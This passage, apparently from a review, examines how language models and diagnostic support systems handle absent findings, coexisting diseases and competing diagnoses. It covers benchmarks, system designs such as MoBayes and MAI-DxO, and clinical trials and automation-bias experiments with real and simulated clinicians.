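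The three models were small (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5), and none of the questions asked for a diagnosis. The models also did much better on real drug labels. With explicit rules and step-by-step reasoning, all three were right about 95% of the time or more at telling a complete warnings section from a single subsection. Larger models might therefore handle a clearly labelled medical record well, but the results are less reassuring for a brief note from a busy clinic.

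Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, studied a similar problem in simulated headache consultations. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the models recognised that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases with a complete history. When the researchers left only 20% of the information, that figure rose to just 13.8%, and the models did not list more possible diagnoses. The list should have grown, because a doctor with so little information would have more diseases left to exclude.

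Examination questions hardly test whether a system can use absent findings. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes a simple program that scores each diagnosis by how often it appears near the patient's findings in a large body of text. Its developers tried ignoring absent findings, treating them as present, and counting them as evidence against a disease. All three methods gave nearly the same results, mainly because the questions contained few absent findings. A system could therefore do well on such questions and still make the kind of mistake seen in the sarcoidosis case.

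### Similar patients, with and without the disease

*SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models rule out diagnoses, using records from real intensive-care patients. For each of 200 diagnoses, it paired a patient who had the disease with one who did not but had similar values for the 20 measurements most useful for recognising it. It gave thirteen models each patient's data from the first 24 hours in intensive care and asked whether the patient had the disease.

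GPT-4o did best on these pairs. It was right for 68% of the individual patients, but right for both patients in only 37% of the pairs. Much of that drop is expected, because both answers must be right. Coin tosses would score 50% and 25%, and a model that always answered "no" would score 50% and zero. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58% and 20%, so it did worse than coin tosses at getting both patients right. The results do not show that similarity made the patients harder to diagnose, since GPT-4o scored only 48% on a separate set of patients who were not in pairs.

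The models tended to answer that the disease was absent. GPT-4o recognised the disease in 50% of the patients who had it and correctly answered "no" for 85% of those who did not. If those rates hold for the matched pairs, as the 68% average suggests, GPT-4o answered "no" for both patients in almost half of the pairs. The other models had the same tendency, with gaps of 30 to 50 percentage points between the two rates.

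A negative result from such a model is only weak evidence against a diagnosis. A negative result from a test with GPT-4o's two rates would lower the woman's probability of a clot only from 15% to 9.4%.

Yu and colleagues also sorted the models' 128,904 wrong answers into four types, based on the explanations given. They classed 22.7% as confusing the diagnosis with the patient's other conditions. Gemini 2.5, for example, diagnosed a sleep disorder in a 78-year-old man in intensive care. Its stated reasons included his dementia and sepsis, the disruption of sleep in intensive care, and the lack of clear evidence against a sleep disorder. The largest group of errors, 34.0%, came from failing to combine several pieces of evidence. These percentages are only a rough guide, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

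This test's answer key is also uncertain because it came from billing codes. Yu and colleagues counted a patient as free of a disease if the record had no code for it, although staff may have missed the disease or left it out. This treats "not recorded" as "absent", the same mistake the benchmark should help detect. The codes also cover the whole stay, while the models received data from only the first day, so some patients may have developed the disease later.

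Some of the questions were probably unanswerable, because the models had no notes or images and the diagnoses included worn joints in the neck. Three physicians agreed that the data were sufficient for reliable diagnosis, but the paper reports no score for doctors on the pairs. The models were also told to answer yes or no even when uncertain, whereas a doctor could order another test.

Part of the tendency to answer "no" may be easy to correct. GPT-4o's stated confidence separated patients with and without the disease fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.83. With a lower cut-off for a "yes", GPT-4o recognised the disease in 65% of the patients who had it, up from 52%, but doctors need a much higher sensitivity to exclude a lung clot. The models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now at least a generation old, and newer ones may do better.

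### Psychiatric disorders with overlapping criteria

In psychiatry, doctors often have no blood test or scan to tell two disorders apart, so they rely on written rules. A patient with depression and hallucinations, for example, might have major depression or schizoaffective disorder. A psychiatrist can't rule out either one without asking whether the psychotic symptoms have lasted at least two weeks outside a period of depression.

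*MENTALBENCH* (2026) uses rules of this kind for 23 disorders to generate 24,750 artificial cases. In one group of cases, the patient's symptoms fit two disorders and the fact that would exclude one is missing, so the correct answer names both. In another group, that fact is present and only one disorder is correct. For each question, a model may choose one or more of four options, and it scores only if it chooses exactly the right ones.

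| Model | Deciding fact missing (two correct answers) | Deciding fact present (one correct answer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.5% | 9.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.8% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.2% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.5% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0% | 74.8% |

No model did well on both groups. The openly available models, such as Gemma and Qwen, often kept a disorder that the evidence had excluded. The commercial models more often dropped one that was still possible. A model that habitually names two disorders, or only one, would make one of these errors without weighing the deciding fact.

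When told to choose only one answer, all the models did well on the cases with a single correct diagnosis. They could identify the best-fitting disorder but had trouble judging whether the evidence had excluded the competing diagnosis. In CLIMB, however, telling the models how many diseases a patient had did not reliably help, perhaps because they had far more than four candidates to choose from.

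The commercial models' low scores on the ambiguous cases may partly reflect the wording of the task. The two correct answers in those cases are alternatives, not disorders the patient has at the same time. A model that took the question to be about what the patient has could reasonably choose only the more likely one. The paper itself blurs this difference when it describes a missing alternative as a missed comorbidity. The cases are also artificial. Two experts rated a sample of 220 as realistic, but the paper gives no scores for psychiatrists on the same questions.

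### When none of the options is right

A system can choose the best option from a list just by comparing the options with each other, but to reject them all, it has to judge whether even the best one fits well enough. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by replacing the correct option in medical examination questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions.

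All six models did worse on the altered questions. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini fell from 93% to 84% and from 96% to 79%, respectively. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%, and the other three models lost between 26 and 37 points.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar answer patterns. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that test-takers learn to avoid "none of the others" because it is seldom the right answer in real examinations. The researchers did not give the altered questions to doctors, who might have lost points as well. The test is also small, and some of the questions may concern treatment instead of diagnosis. Handler and colleagues later found a similar weakness when they removed the correct option and let models decline to answer.

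### How far should one new finding change the diagnosis?

Most negative findings should make a diagnosis slightly less likely, and some should not change its probability at all. A script concordance test measures this kind of judgement. The test-taker reads a case and a possible diagnosis, receives a new piece of information, and rates how much more or less likely the diagnosis has become. The score depends on how closely the answer matches those of an expert panel. For the woman, the new information might be that her calves are the same size, and the best answer would be that a clot is only slightly less likely.

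PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises a 2025 study in which McCoy and colleagues gave ten language models 750 questions of this type. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. The reasoning models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior trainees or fully qualified specialists.

The models tended to revise their answers by large amounts and often failed to leave them unchanged when new information was irrelevant. Reasoning models were especially likely to choose extreme answers. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5%, below GPT-4o's 63.6%, but the reasoning models did best on the altered examination questions. Working through a case step by step may help a model reject a wrong option but also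 lead it to give too much weight to a minor finding.

A model that overreacts to weak evidence could rule out the clot because both calves are normal. The published summaries do not show how often this happens, because they do not separate findings that count against a diagnosis from those that support it. The scoring also favours doctors because it rewards agreement with other doctors, so a model could lose points for disagreeing with a panel that was wrong. The questions in *ER-Reason* (2025), a newer benchmark, are closer to practice because emergency physicians wrote them from real patient notes, and successive questions add evidence to the same case.

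Language models have done better when the new information is the result of a well-studied test. In a preprint by Brodeur and colleagues, o1-preview estimated the probability of disease before and after testing in five primary care cases. The researchers compared its estimates with reference values from the medical literature and with the answers of 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Overall, the model was about as accurate as GPT-4, but for a stress test for heart disease it came closer to the reference values than either GPT-4 or the clinicians. Five cases is a small sample, and published figures for a stress test show how much a negative result should count. No such figures exist for most of the remarks and half-recorded symptoms in a patient's notes.

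## Which designs keep several diagnoses under consideration?

Developers have tried several ways to stop a system from settling on one diagnosis too early. Most of these designs help the system compare competing diagnoses, but few allow two to be true at once. Developers have tested most of these designs on patients with a single correct diagnosis, so a high score does not show that a system would find both heart failure and pneumonia in the 74-year-old woman.

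### A separate probability model

One approach is to use the language model only for conversation, not for diagnosis. *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the language model turns the patient's replies into findings and puts the system's questions into everyday words. A separate program keeps a probability for each disease, chooses the questions and decides when to stop. The design resembles the early Bayesian programs, except that nobody has to enter findings in a fixed vocabulary.

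The probability program uses a table of how common each disease is and how often it causes each finding. For the main test, the researchers calculated this table from about a million computer-generated patients in DDXPlus, one of CLIMB's two sources. The table covers 49 diseases and 314 findings. After each reply, the program updates the probabilities with Bayes' theorem, then selects the remaining question that it estimates would most reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis.

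If a patient gives an uncertain answer such as "I think so", the program gives the reply a weight of 0.5, which moves the probability of the finding halfway towards a neutral value of 1. In the earlier invented example, fever occurs in 80% of people with pneumonia and 10% of people without it, so a definite fever multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 8. An uncertain fever changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.55, so it multiplies the odds by about 1.6.

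On 100 simulated DDXPlus patients, MoBayes ranked the correct diagnosis first in 82% of cases, compared with 60% for the best rival method using the same small language model. Much of this lead probably came from the table, because the same generator produced both the test patients and the patients used to build the table. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote the table and generated 50 patients. MoBayes scored 70%, GPT-5.4 alone scored 72%, and the small model alone scored 52%. The design brought the small model close to the much larger one, but not ahead of it, when both relied on the same knowledge.

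Every patient in these tests had one disease, and the program's probabilities must add up to 1. For the woman with a raised heart marker and a fever, the one-disease calculation gave heart failure 0.55 and pneumonia 0.24. With a threshold of 0.8 for giving a diagnosis, MoBayes would keep asking questions. If the answers raised heart failure above 0.8, it would stop, and pneumonia would be below 0.2.

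The researchers suggest that developers could add a noisy-OR model without changing how the program represents its beliefs. Handling coexisting diseases does require changing that representation, because the program needs a probability for each combination. The 49 diseases form 1,225 sets of one or two and 231,525 sets of up to four. MoBayes takes about 50 milliseconds to choose a question, and the time grows in proportion to the number of candidates. At that rate, it would need just over a second per question to allow for pairs, which looks practical, but about four minutes to allow for sets of up to four. The decision tree in CLIMB also suggests that choosing questions for whole sets of diseases can work, although it covered only seven respiratory diseases.

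MoBayes also depends on what the language model extracts from the conversation. The researchers examined 83 wrong diagnoses from versions that used six different language models. In 41 of them, the system had recorded at least three findings that were not in the patient's record. After the patient's opening statement, MoBayes ignores anything that does not answer the current question. If the woman mentioned her boiler's fumes while answering a question about fever, it would ignore the remark.

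### Pairing DXplain with a language model

Feldman and colleagues, who compared DXplain with two language models, proposed a similar design but did not test it. A language model would read the case and explain the results, while DXplain would produce the diagnoses from its tables. Doctors would not have to translate findings into DXplain's vocabulary, but the language model's translation would need checking, given the errors in MoBayes.

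A simpler way to combine DXplain and ChatGPT would be to merge their lists. Across all versions of the 36 test cases, both systems missed the correct diagnosis in five. A merged list would have included it in the other 31 (86%), compared with 27 for DXplain alone, but could have had up to 50 entries, since each system was allowed 25. Merging would make a doctor less likely to overlook a disease, but the doctor would still have to work out which entries were correct. Each test case had one correct diagnosis, so the results provide no evidence about coexisting diseases.

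### A simulated panel with a challenger

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, give them these roles:

- The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each new finding.
- The second chooses up to three tests per round that would best separate the leading diagnoses.
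- The third, the challenger, looks for signs of anchoring, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.
- The fourth argues for cheaper tests.
- The fifth checks that the test requests are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives a final diagnosis. The ranked list and the challenger are meant to prevent anchoring and premature closure.

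The researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 case conferences from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with a few sentences about the patient. Another language model had the full case and gave findings only when asked, and it made up plausible results for tests that the published case did not mention. A third model graded the final diagnosis. Twenty-one generalist physicians worked through the 56 most recent cases in the same way, without reference materials.

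| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians (56 cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across the language models tested, and weaker models gained the most. For o3, a single panel produced a statistically significant reduction in cost, but its three-point gain in accuracy was not significant. Combining several panels produced a statistically significant gain in o3's accuracy.

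Nori and colleagues also read cases in which the panel and o3 alone disagreed. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. o3 alone kept to antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital from the first round, asked about hand sanitizer and reached the right answer for $795. The design is meant to produce this behaviour, but the researchers did not report a version without the challenger, so that role's contribution is unknown.

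A later version appeared in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system scored 83% on the journal cases and 80% on a separate set of emergency-department cases. According to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, physicians scored 22% on the journal cases unaided and 36% with textbooks and web searches, and 47% on the emergency cases. The report adds that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard, whereas the study used general physicians.

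These results do not show whether MAI-DxO can recognise coexisting diseases, because each journal case has one target answer. Under the 2025 grading rules, an answer that adds an unrelated diagnosis to the correct one is wrong, although a related complication is acceptable. If the target for the woman were pneumonia, the grader could reject "pneumonia and heart failure" unless it accepted the heart failure as a complication. The cases also suit a search for one explanation, as the review of 220 similar case records showed. None of the patients was healthy, so the researchers could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people.

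The panel's list also has only three places for the woman's four candidate diagnoses, so it would probably omit the lung clot, which is the least likely but most dangerous of them. The challenger might add it back, but it is instructed to argue against the leading diagnosis, and a clot does not contradict heart failure.

### Training a model to question patients

Some developers train a system to ask better questions instead of adding a separate program or panel. *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (2022) describes an early example, in which one part of the system chooses the questions and another predicts the whole differential after every reply. Training penalizes each question but can reward the system for asking about a finding that the patient has. This encourages the system to keep several diagnoses open, but the differential still does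 not show which of them the patient has at the same time.

Dr. Assistant, a language model from the Chinese company Baidu, suggests questions to a doctor during a consultation. It is one of the few systems that researchers have tested on patients with several diagnoses. In *Dr. Assistant*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from an existing model, Qwen3-14B, and built 11 templates from clinical guidelines. Each template lists the diseases that can cause one symptom and the information that distinguishes them. Before each question, the model lists its current diagnoses and the information it still needs. Training rewarded it for matching reference consultations and penalised it for straying from the template.

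The test used 242 patient profiles with one to six diagnoses each. A language model played the patient, and after five rounds the researchers compared Dr. Assistant's diagnoses with those in the profile. Their main measure, recall, gives partial credit for a related disease. An exact match with a true diagnosis earns 1 point, and a disease from the same broad chapter of the international classification earns 0.2. If a system answered only "COPD flare-up" for the woman, it would get 0.2 for pneumonia, which is also a respiratory disease, and 0 for heart failure. Its average would be 0.1.

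| Diagnoses per patient | Dr. Assistant | Qwen3-14B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Dr. Assistant performed about as well as the larger models on patients with one diagnosis and better than them on patients with two to four. The results for patients with five and six diagnoses are erratic. Some models scored zero on one group and well on the other, which suggests that there were very few such patients.

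Dr. Assistant may lead because it has become more willing to list several diagnoses, rather than because it asks better questions. It listed an average of 2.2 diagnoses per patient, against 1.8 for GPT-5, and its precision, the share of listed diagnoses that were right, was slightly lower (0.47 against 0.48). Its average recall was 0.51 after three, five and ten rounds, so the later questions added almost nothing. In CLIMB, too, extra questions did not help models find the remaining diseases.

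The training did not focus on coexisting diseases either. The researchers generated the practice consultations from the single-symptom templates and told the simulated doctor to diagnose only diseases in the template. A template for breathlessness could contain both of the woman's diseases, but one for fever would probably leave out heart failure. Some of the extra diagnoses in the test may also be minor. One sample patient has a form of asthma and a probably harmless lung nodule. Guo and colleagues do not report how often any model named the exact set of diagnoses.

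### Step-by-step clinical algorithms

ePOCT+, the algorithm for sick children, avoids competition between diagnoses because it checks each one against its own rules. A child can therefore meet the conditions for more than one diagnosis. For example, a positive malaria test might lead to a diagnosis of malaria while fast breathing and a cough lead to one of pneumonia, and neither result would make the other less likely.

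A fixed algorithm also makes clinicians look for signs that the first complaint might not suggest. It can require a breathing check for every child, whereas a language model that starts with "fever" may generate questions mainly about causes of fever. However, a fixed algorithm cannot follow up a fact that its designers did not anticipate.

Separate rules can also produce too many diagnoses, because they do not allow for explaining away. Suppose similar rules for adults included one that diagnosed a COPD flare-up in anyone with known COPD and new breathlessness. The woman would meet this rule, although heart failure and pneumonia already account for her breathlessness. The rules would need exceptions for such overlaps, and the number of possible overlaps grows quickly with the number of diseases.

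Clinicians have used ePOCT+ with children who had several conditions. For CLIMB, Kesmen and colleagues used confirmed diagnoses from a group of these patients to calculate which conditions tend to occur together. Those records show that the tool works where comorbidity is common, but not how often clinicians using it found every disease a child had. Measuring that would require an independent and more thorough assessment of the same children.

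### Simpler measures

The easiest change is to ask a language model for every disease the patient has. CLIMB's instructions did this, but the models still rarely named the exact set, even when given the number of diseases. This is still worth doing, since a doctor who asks for "the diagnosis" invites a single answer, but it does not make the model collect the right evidence.

Designers could also make the system list the findings that its diagnosis does not explain. If it diagnosed the woman with heart failure, it would have to list her fever as unexplained, and a doctor could then look for an infection. INTERNIST-1 worked in a similar way, and this design would share its weakness. The list would not point to the lung clot, because heart failure already explains every finding that the clot would explain.

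None of the studies described here measured whether such a list helps a language model, but CLIMB would be suitable for testing this. Each disease in its patients has a finding of its own, so a missed disease should usually leave something unexplained. The patients also have unrelated complaints, which would show whether the model wrongly adds diseases to explain them.

A system can also decline to answer when it is unsure. MoBayes does this by raising the threshold that a diagnosis has to pass. In a test on 50 DDXPlus patients, it got 39 right and 11 wrong with no threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, it answered for only 32 patients and got 28 right and 4 wrong. It therefore avoided 7 wrong diagnoses but also withheld 11 correct ones.

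Language models can also decline to give a diagnosis, but whether they do may depend on how the patient talks. In the MoBayes tests, the small language model working alone gave a diagnosis in 78% of consultations with cooperative simulated patients, but in 36% when the patients were distrustful and gave short answers. MoBayes gave a diagnosis in 96% of consultations with each kind of patient. With distrustful patients, the two were right about equally often when they gave a diagnosis (89% and 88%).

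When a patient has two treatable diseases, a program that assumes only one may abstain despite strong evidence for both, because it splits the probability between them and neither passes the threshold. It would be more useful to decide on each disease separately. For the woman, the system could report heart failure as present, pneumonia as uncertain until she has a chest X-ray, and a lung clot as not yet excluded. MoBayes cannot do this in its current form, and its developers tested abstention only on patients with one disease.

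## What happens when clinicians use these systems with real patients?

A system that does well on its own may still do little for patients, because clinicians combine its suggestions with what they already think. In the main randomised trials with real patients, diagnostic systems have not clearly improved or worsened patients' health. Experiments with written and simulated cases suggest this is partly because correct suggestions help doctors but wrong ones mislead them.

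### Isabel in Swiss emergency departments

*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports DDx-BRO, a cluster-randomised crossover trial of the commercial program Isabel in four Swiss emergency departments. Each department alternated between periods with and without Isabel, in randomised order.

The 1,204 patients were adults with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague complaints such as weakness. In the Isabel periods, a doctor in training took the history, examined the patient, typed in the findings that seemed relevant and read the program's suggestions. The researchers then checked whether any of four things had happened within 14 days: the patient died, the patient needed unplanned medical care, the diagnosis changed, or a ward unexpectedly sent the patient to intensive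 care in the first 24 hours.

| | With Isabel | Usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any of the four outcomes | 18% | 18% |
| Diagnosis changed | 7% | 9% |
| Unplanned care within 7 days | 10% | 7% |
| Unplanned care within 14 days | 12% | 11% |
| CT scan in the emergency department | 40% | 38% |
| No alternative diagnosis recorded at discharge | 79% | 78% |

Isabel made no difference to the main outcome. The only statistically significant difference in the table is the extra unplanned care within seven days. This may be due to chance, since the researchers compared many outcomes and the gap had mostly closed by day 14.

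The trial had a good chance of detecting a benefit from Isabel. Hautz and colleagues chose complaints with many possible causes, and study nurses reminded doctors to use the program. The doctors used it for all but 40 of 559 patients. But a consultant also discussed every case with the doctor in training, and may have caught some of the missed diagnoses that Isabel would have suggested.

The researchers offer another explanation for why Isabel had done better on vignettes, which test only reasoning. In an emergency department, a doctor may also fail to collect a finding or be looking after several patients at once, and a list of diagnoses does little about either problem.

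The main outcome was also an imprecise measure of diagnostic error. When two consultants reviewed the full records of 100 patients, they found a missed chance to make the diagnosis in 54% of those who had one of the four outcomes and in 4% of the others, so roughly half of the outcomes had little to do with diagnosis. If Isabel had prevented a fifth of the rest, the rate would have fallen from 18% to about 16%, but the trial was designed to detect a drop of five points. The results rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

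Isabel may have helped women, whose diagnosis later changed in 7% of cases with the program and 13% without it. Men showed no such benefit. Hautz and colleagues suggest this may be because women more often have vague symptoms that are hard to diagnose, but they describe the finding as exploratory.

Two earlier trials of other kinds of decision support also found no clear effect on diagnosis. One, in Belgium, tested software that suggested laboratory tests and covered 10,663 patients of family doctors. The other assigned about 1,900 outpatients to care with or without a general decision-support tool.

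### A language model that checks notes in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and often work without a doctor to consult. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a 2025 trial of AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes as they type. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor problem and red for a critical one, and the officer can ignore any of these signals.

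The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. They followed 9,347 patients for 14 days to see how many had a treatment failure, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed more urgent care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription or death.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it, while at another the figures were 401 and 1,088. The adjusted comparison is fairer, but it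 is weak evidence of a benefit because the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

The trial was too small to settle the question because the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference (Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

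The tool did improve what officers wrote down. Six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool. Treatment plans improved by a similar amount. In an earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same network, clinicians with an almost identical tool also made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, because both found better documented decisions and only the trial was designed mainly to test whether patients did better.

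A tool that prompts officers to write more can make their notes look better without making the diagnosis more accurate, so having someone else examine the same patient is a stronger check than grading notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) did this at two Nigerian clinics in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*. On-site physicians assessed and treated the same patients as the health workers, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

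The Kenyan officers often did not act on good advice. The family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In 72% of cases, the physicians considered the officers' decision to follow or not follow the advice unjustified.

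### Did the Kenyan tool find second diseases?

Michigan Public reports that a four-month-old boy came to one of the clinics with a fever and a stuffy nose, and the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert from the tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later diagnosed a heart defect he was born with. A cold was a reasonable explanation for his fever, so without the alert she would have sent him home.

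The trial offers some evidence on how often this happens, because the researchers also counted new diagnoses of high blood pressure and diabetes. Most patients had a fever or an infection, so either condition would usually have been a second diagnosis. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% for officers without it. The two groups tested similar shares of at-risk patients for diabetes (5.1% with the tool and 5.8% without). Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial did not show that the tool helped officers find more of these conditions.

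It is unclear why. The tool can only check what an officer has typed, so if an officer did not measure a patient's blood pressure, it would have had no reading to check. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better.

### How an incomplete list can harm a patient

Suppose a system gives the 74-year-old woman's doctor a list that puts pneumonia first and leaves out heart failure. The doctor might have thought of heart failure without the system, but the list looks complete and pneumonia explains the fever. The patient gets antibiotics but no treatment for heart failure.

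A Japanese experiment suggests that a list can displace a doctor's own ideas in this way. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), 22 physicians each read 16 vignettes based on real patients and listed up to three diagnoses per case. Half of the physicians also saw ten suggestions from an AI system. The researchers chose the cases so that the suggestions included the correct diagnosis in exactly half of them.

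| Share of cases with the correct diagnosis | With the AI list | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases where the AI list included it | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Cases where the AI list left it out | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| All cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |

Physicians with the list did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects almost cancelled out. The differences were not statistically significant in this small study. In 15% of all cases, physicians with the list wrote down only incorrect diagnoses taken from it.

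A second analysis of the same experiment, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), compared the physicians' diagnoses with the AI's suggestions. Among physicians who saw the AI's list, 70% of diagnoses matched a suggestion. Among those who didn't, 55% still matched, because physicians and the AI often listed the same diseases. Both groups listed nearly three diagnoses per case, so the extra matches replaced diagnoses the physicians would otherwise have listed.

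The AI list influenced physicians' third diagnosis more than their first. Third choices matched an AI suggestion 62% of the time with the list and 43% without it, while first choices matched 80% of the time with the list and 70% without it. A doctor who thinks the woman has pneumonia would probably rank heart failure second or third, where an AI list that omits heart failure is most likely to displace it.

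### Long lists and conflicting treatments

A long list can do harm by prompting unnecessary tests. Marcin and colleagues warned in the protocol for the DDx-BRO trial that a rare disease on the list might lead doctors to order expensive tests for a patient with a common complaint. In the trial, however, doctors ordered similar numbers of scans with and without Isabel, and the average cost of an emergency visit was about the same. The doctors may have ignored the unlikely suggestions, which would also explain why the program did not improve their diagnoses.

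Treatment for one disease can also make another worse. If the woman's doctors thought she had a COPD flare-up, they might give her steroids, which make the body retain fluid and weaken its defences against infection. This could worsen her heart failure and her pneumonia. If they diagnosed only pneumonia and her blood pressure was low, they might give her fluids through a drip, and her weak heart might not cope with the extra volume. A system that suggests one correct diagnosis can therefore still lead to harmful treatment.

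Neither DDx-BRO nor the Penda trial measured this kind of harm separately. Some of it would have shown up as return visits or changed diagnoses, but a patient whose treatment worsened another disease over several months would have looked like a success after 14 days.

### When the system is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. In the best-known experiment on automation bias in diagnosis, published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed 457 hospital clinicians (doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) vignettes of real patients with acute respiratory failure. The experiment used the same three diseases as the woman's case.

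According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the clinicians judged separately whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or COPD, so they could diagnose more than one disease in the same patient. They worked on two vignettes without help, and 73% of their judgements were correct. For six others, they also saw an AI model's rating of how likely each disease was. Some of these models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had deliberately biased others. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

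Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a map of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73% |
| --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The biased models worsened clinicians' diagnoses much more than the standard models improved them. The explanations barely helped, even when they showed that the model was relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means.

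Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have. An 80-year-old with heart failure alone might have received antibiotics for pneumonia as well. If a clinician's errors were independent, accuracy of 73% per judgement would mean getting all three diseases right for 39% of patients, and accuracy of 62% would mean 24%. This is a rough illustration, since a clinician who misreads one disease probably misreads the others too.

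The clinicians took part through a web survey and could not examine patients. Real models are also rarely as biased as the ones the researchers built. The experiment shows that clinicians often fail to notice a bad model, but it does not show how much harm this does in hospitals.

Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 2026 review mentioned earlier, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. The review reports that when a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

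### Wrong advice from language models

Researchers have found similar effects with language models, though the evidence is thinner. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which AI-trained physicians could choose whether to consult the model. One group received advice that included some errors, and a control group received advice without errors. AI-Rx, a newsletter that appears to describe this trial, reports that the physicians exposed to errors scored 14 percentage points below the control group's 84.9%. A newsletter is a weak source for exact figures, but the drop is similar in size to the one in Jabbour's experiment.

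*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and updates its suggestions during it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, about half of them with the assistant. After adjustment, the doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it.

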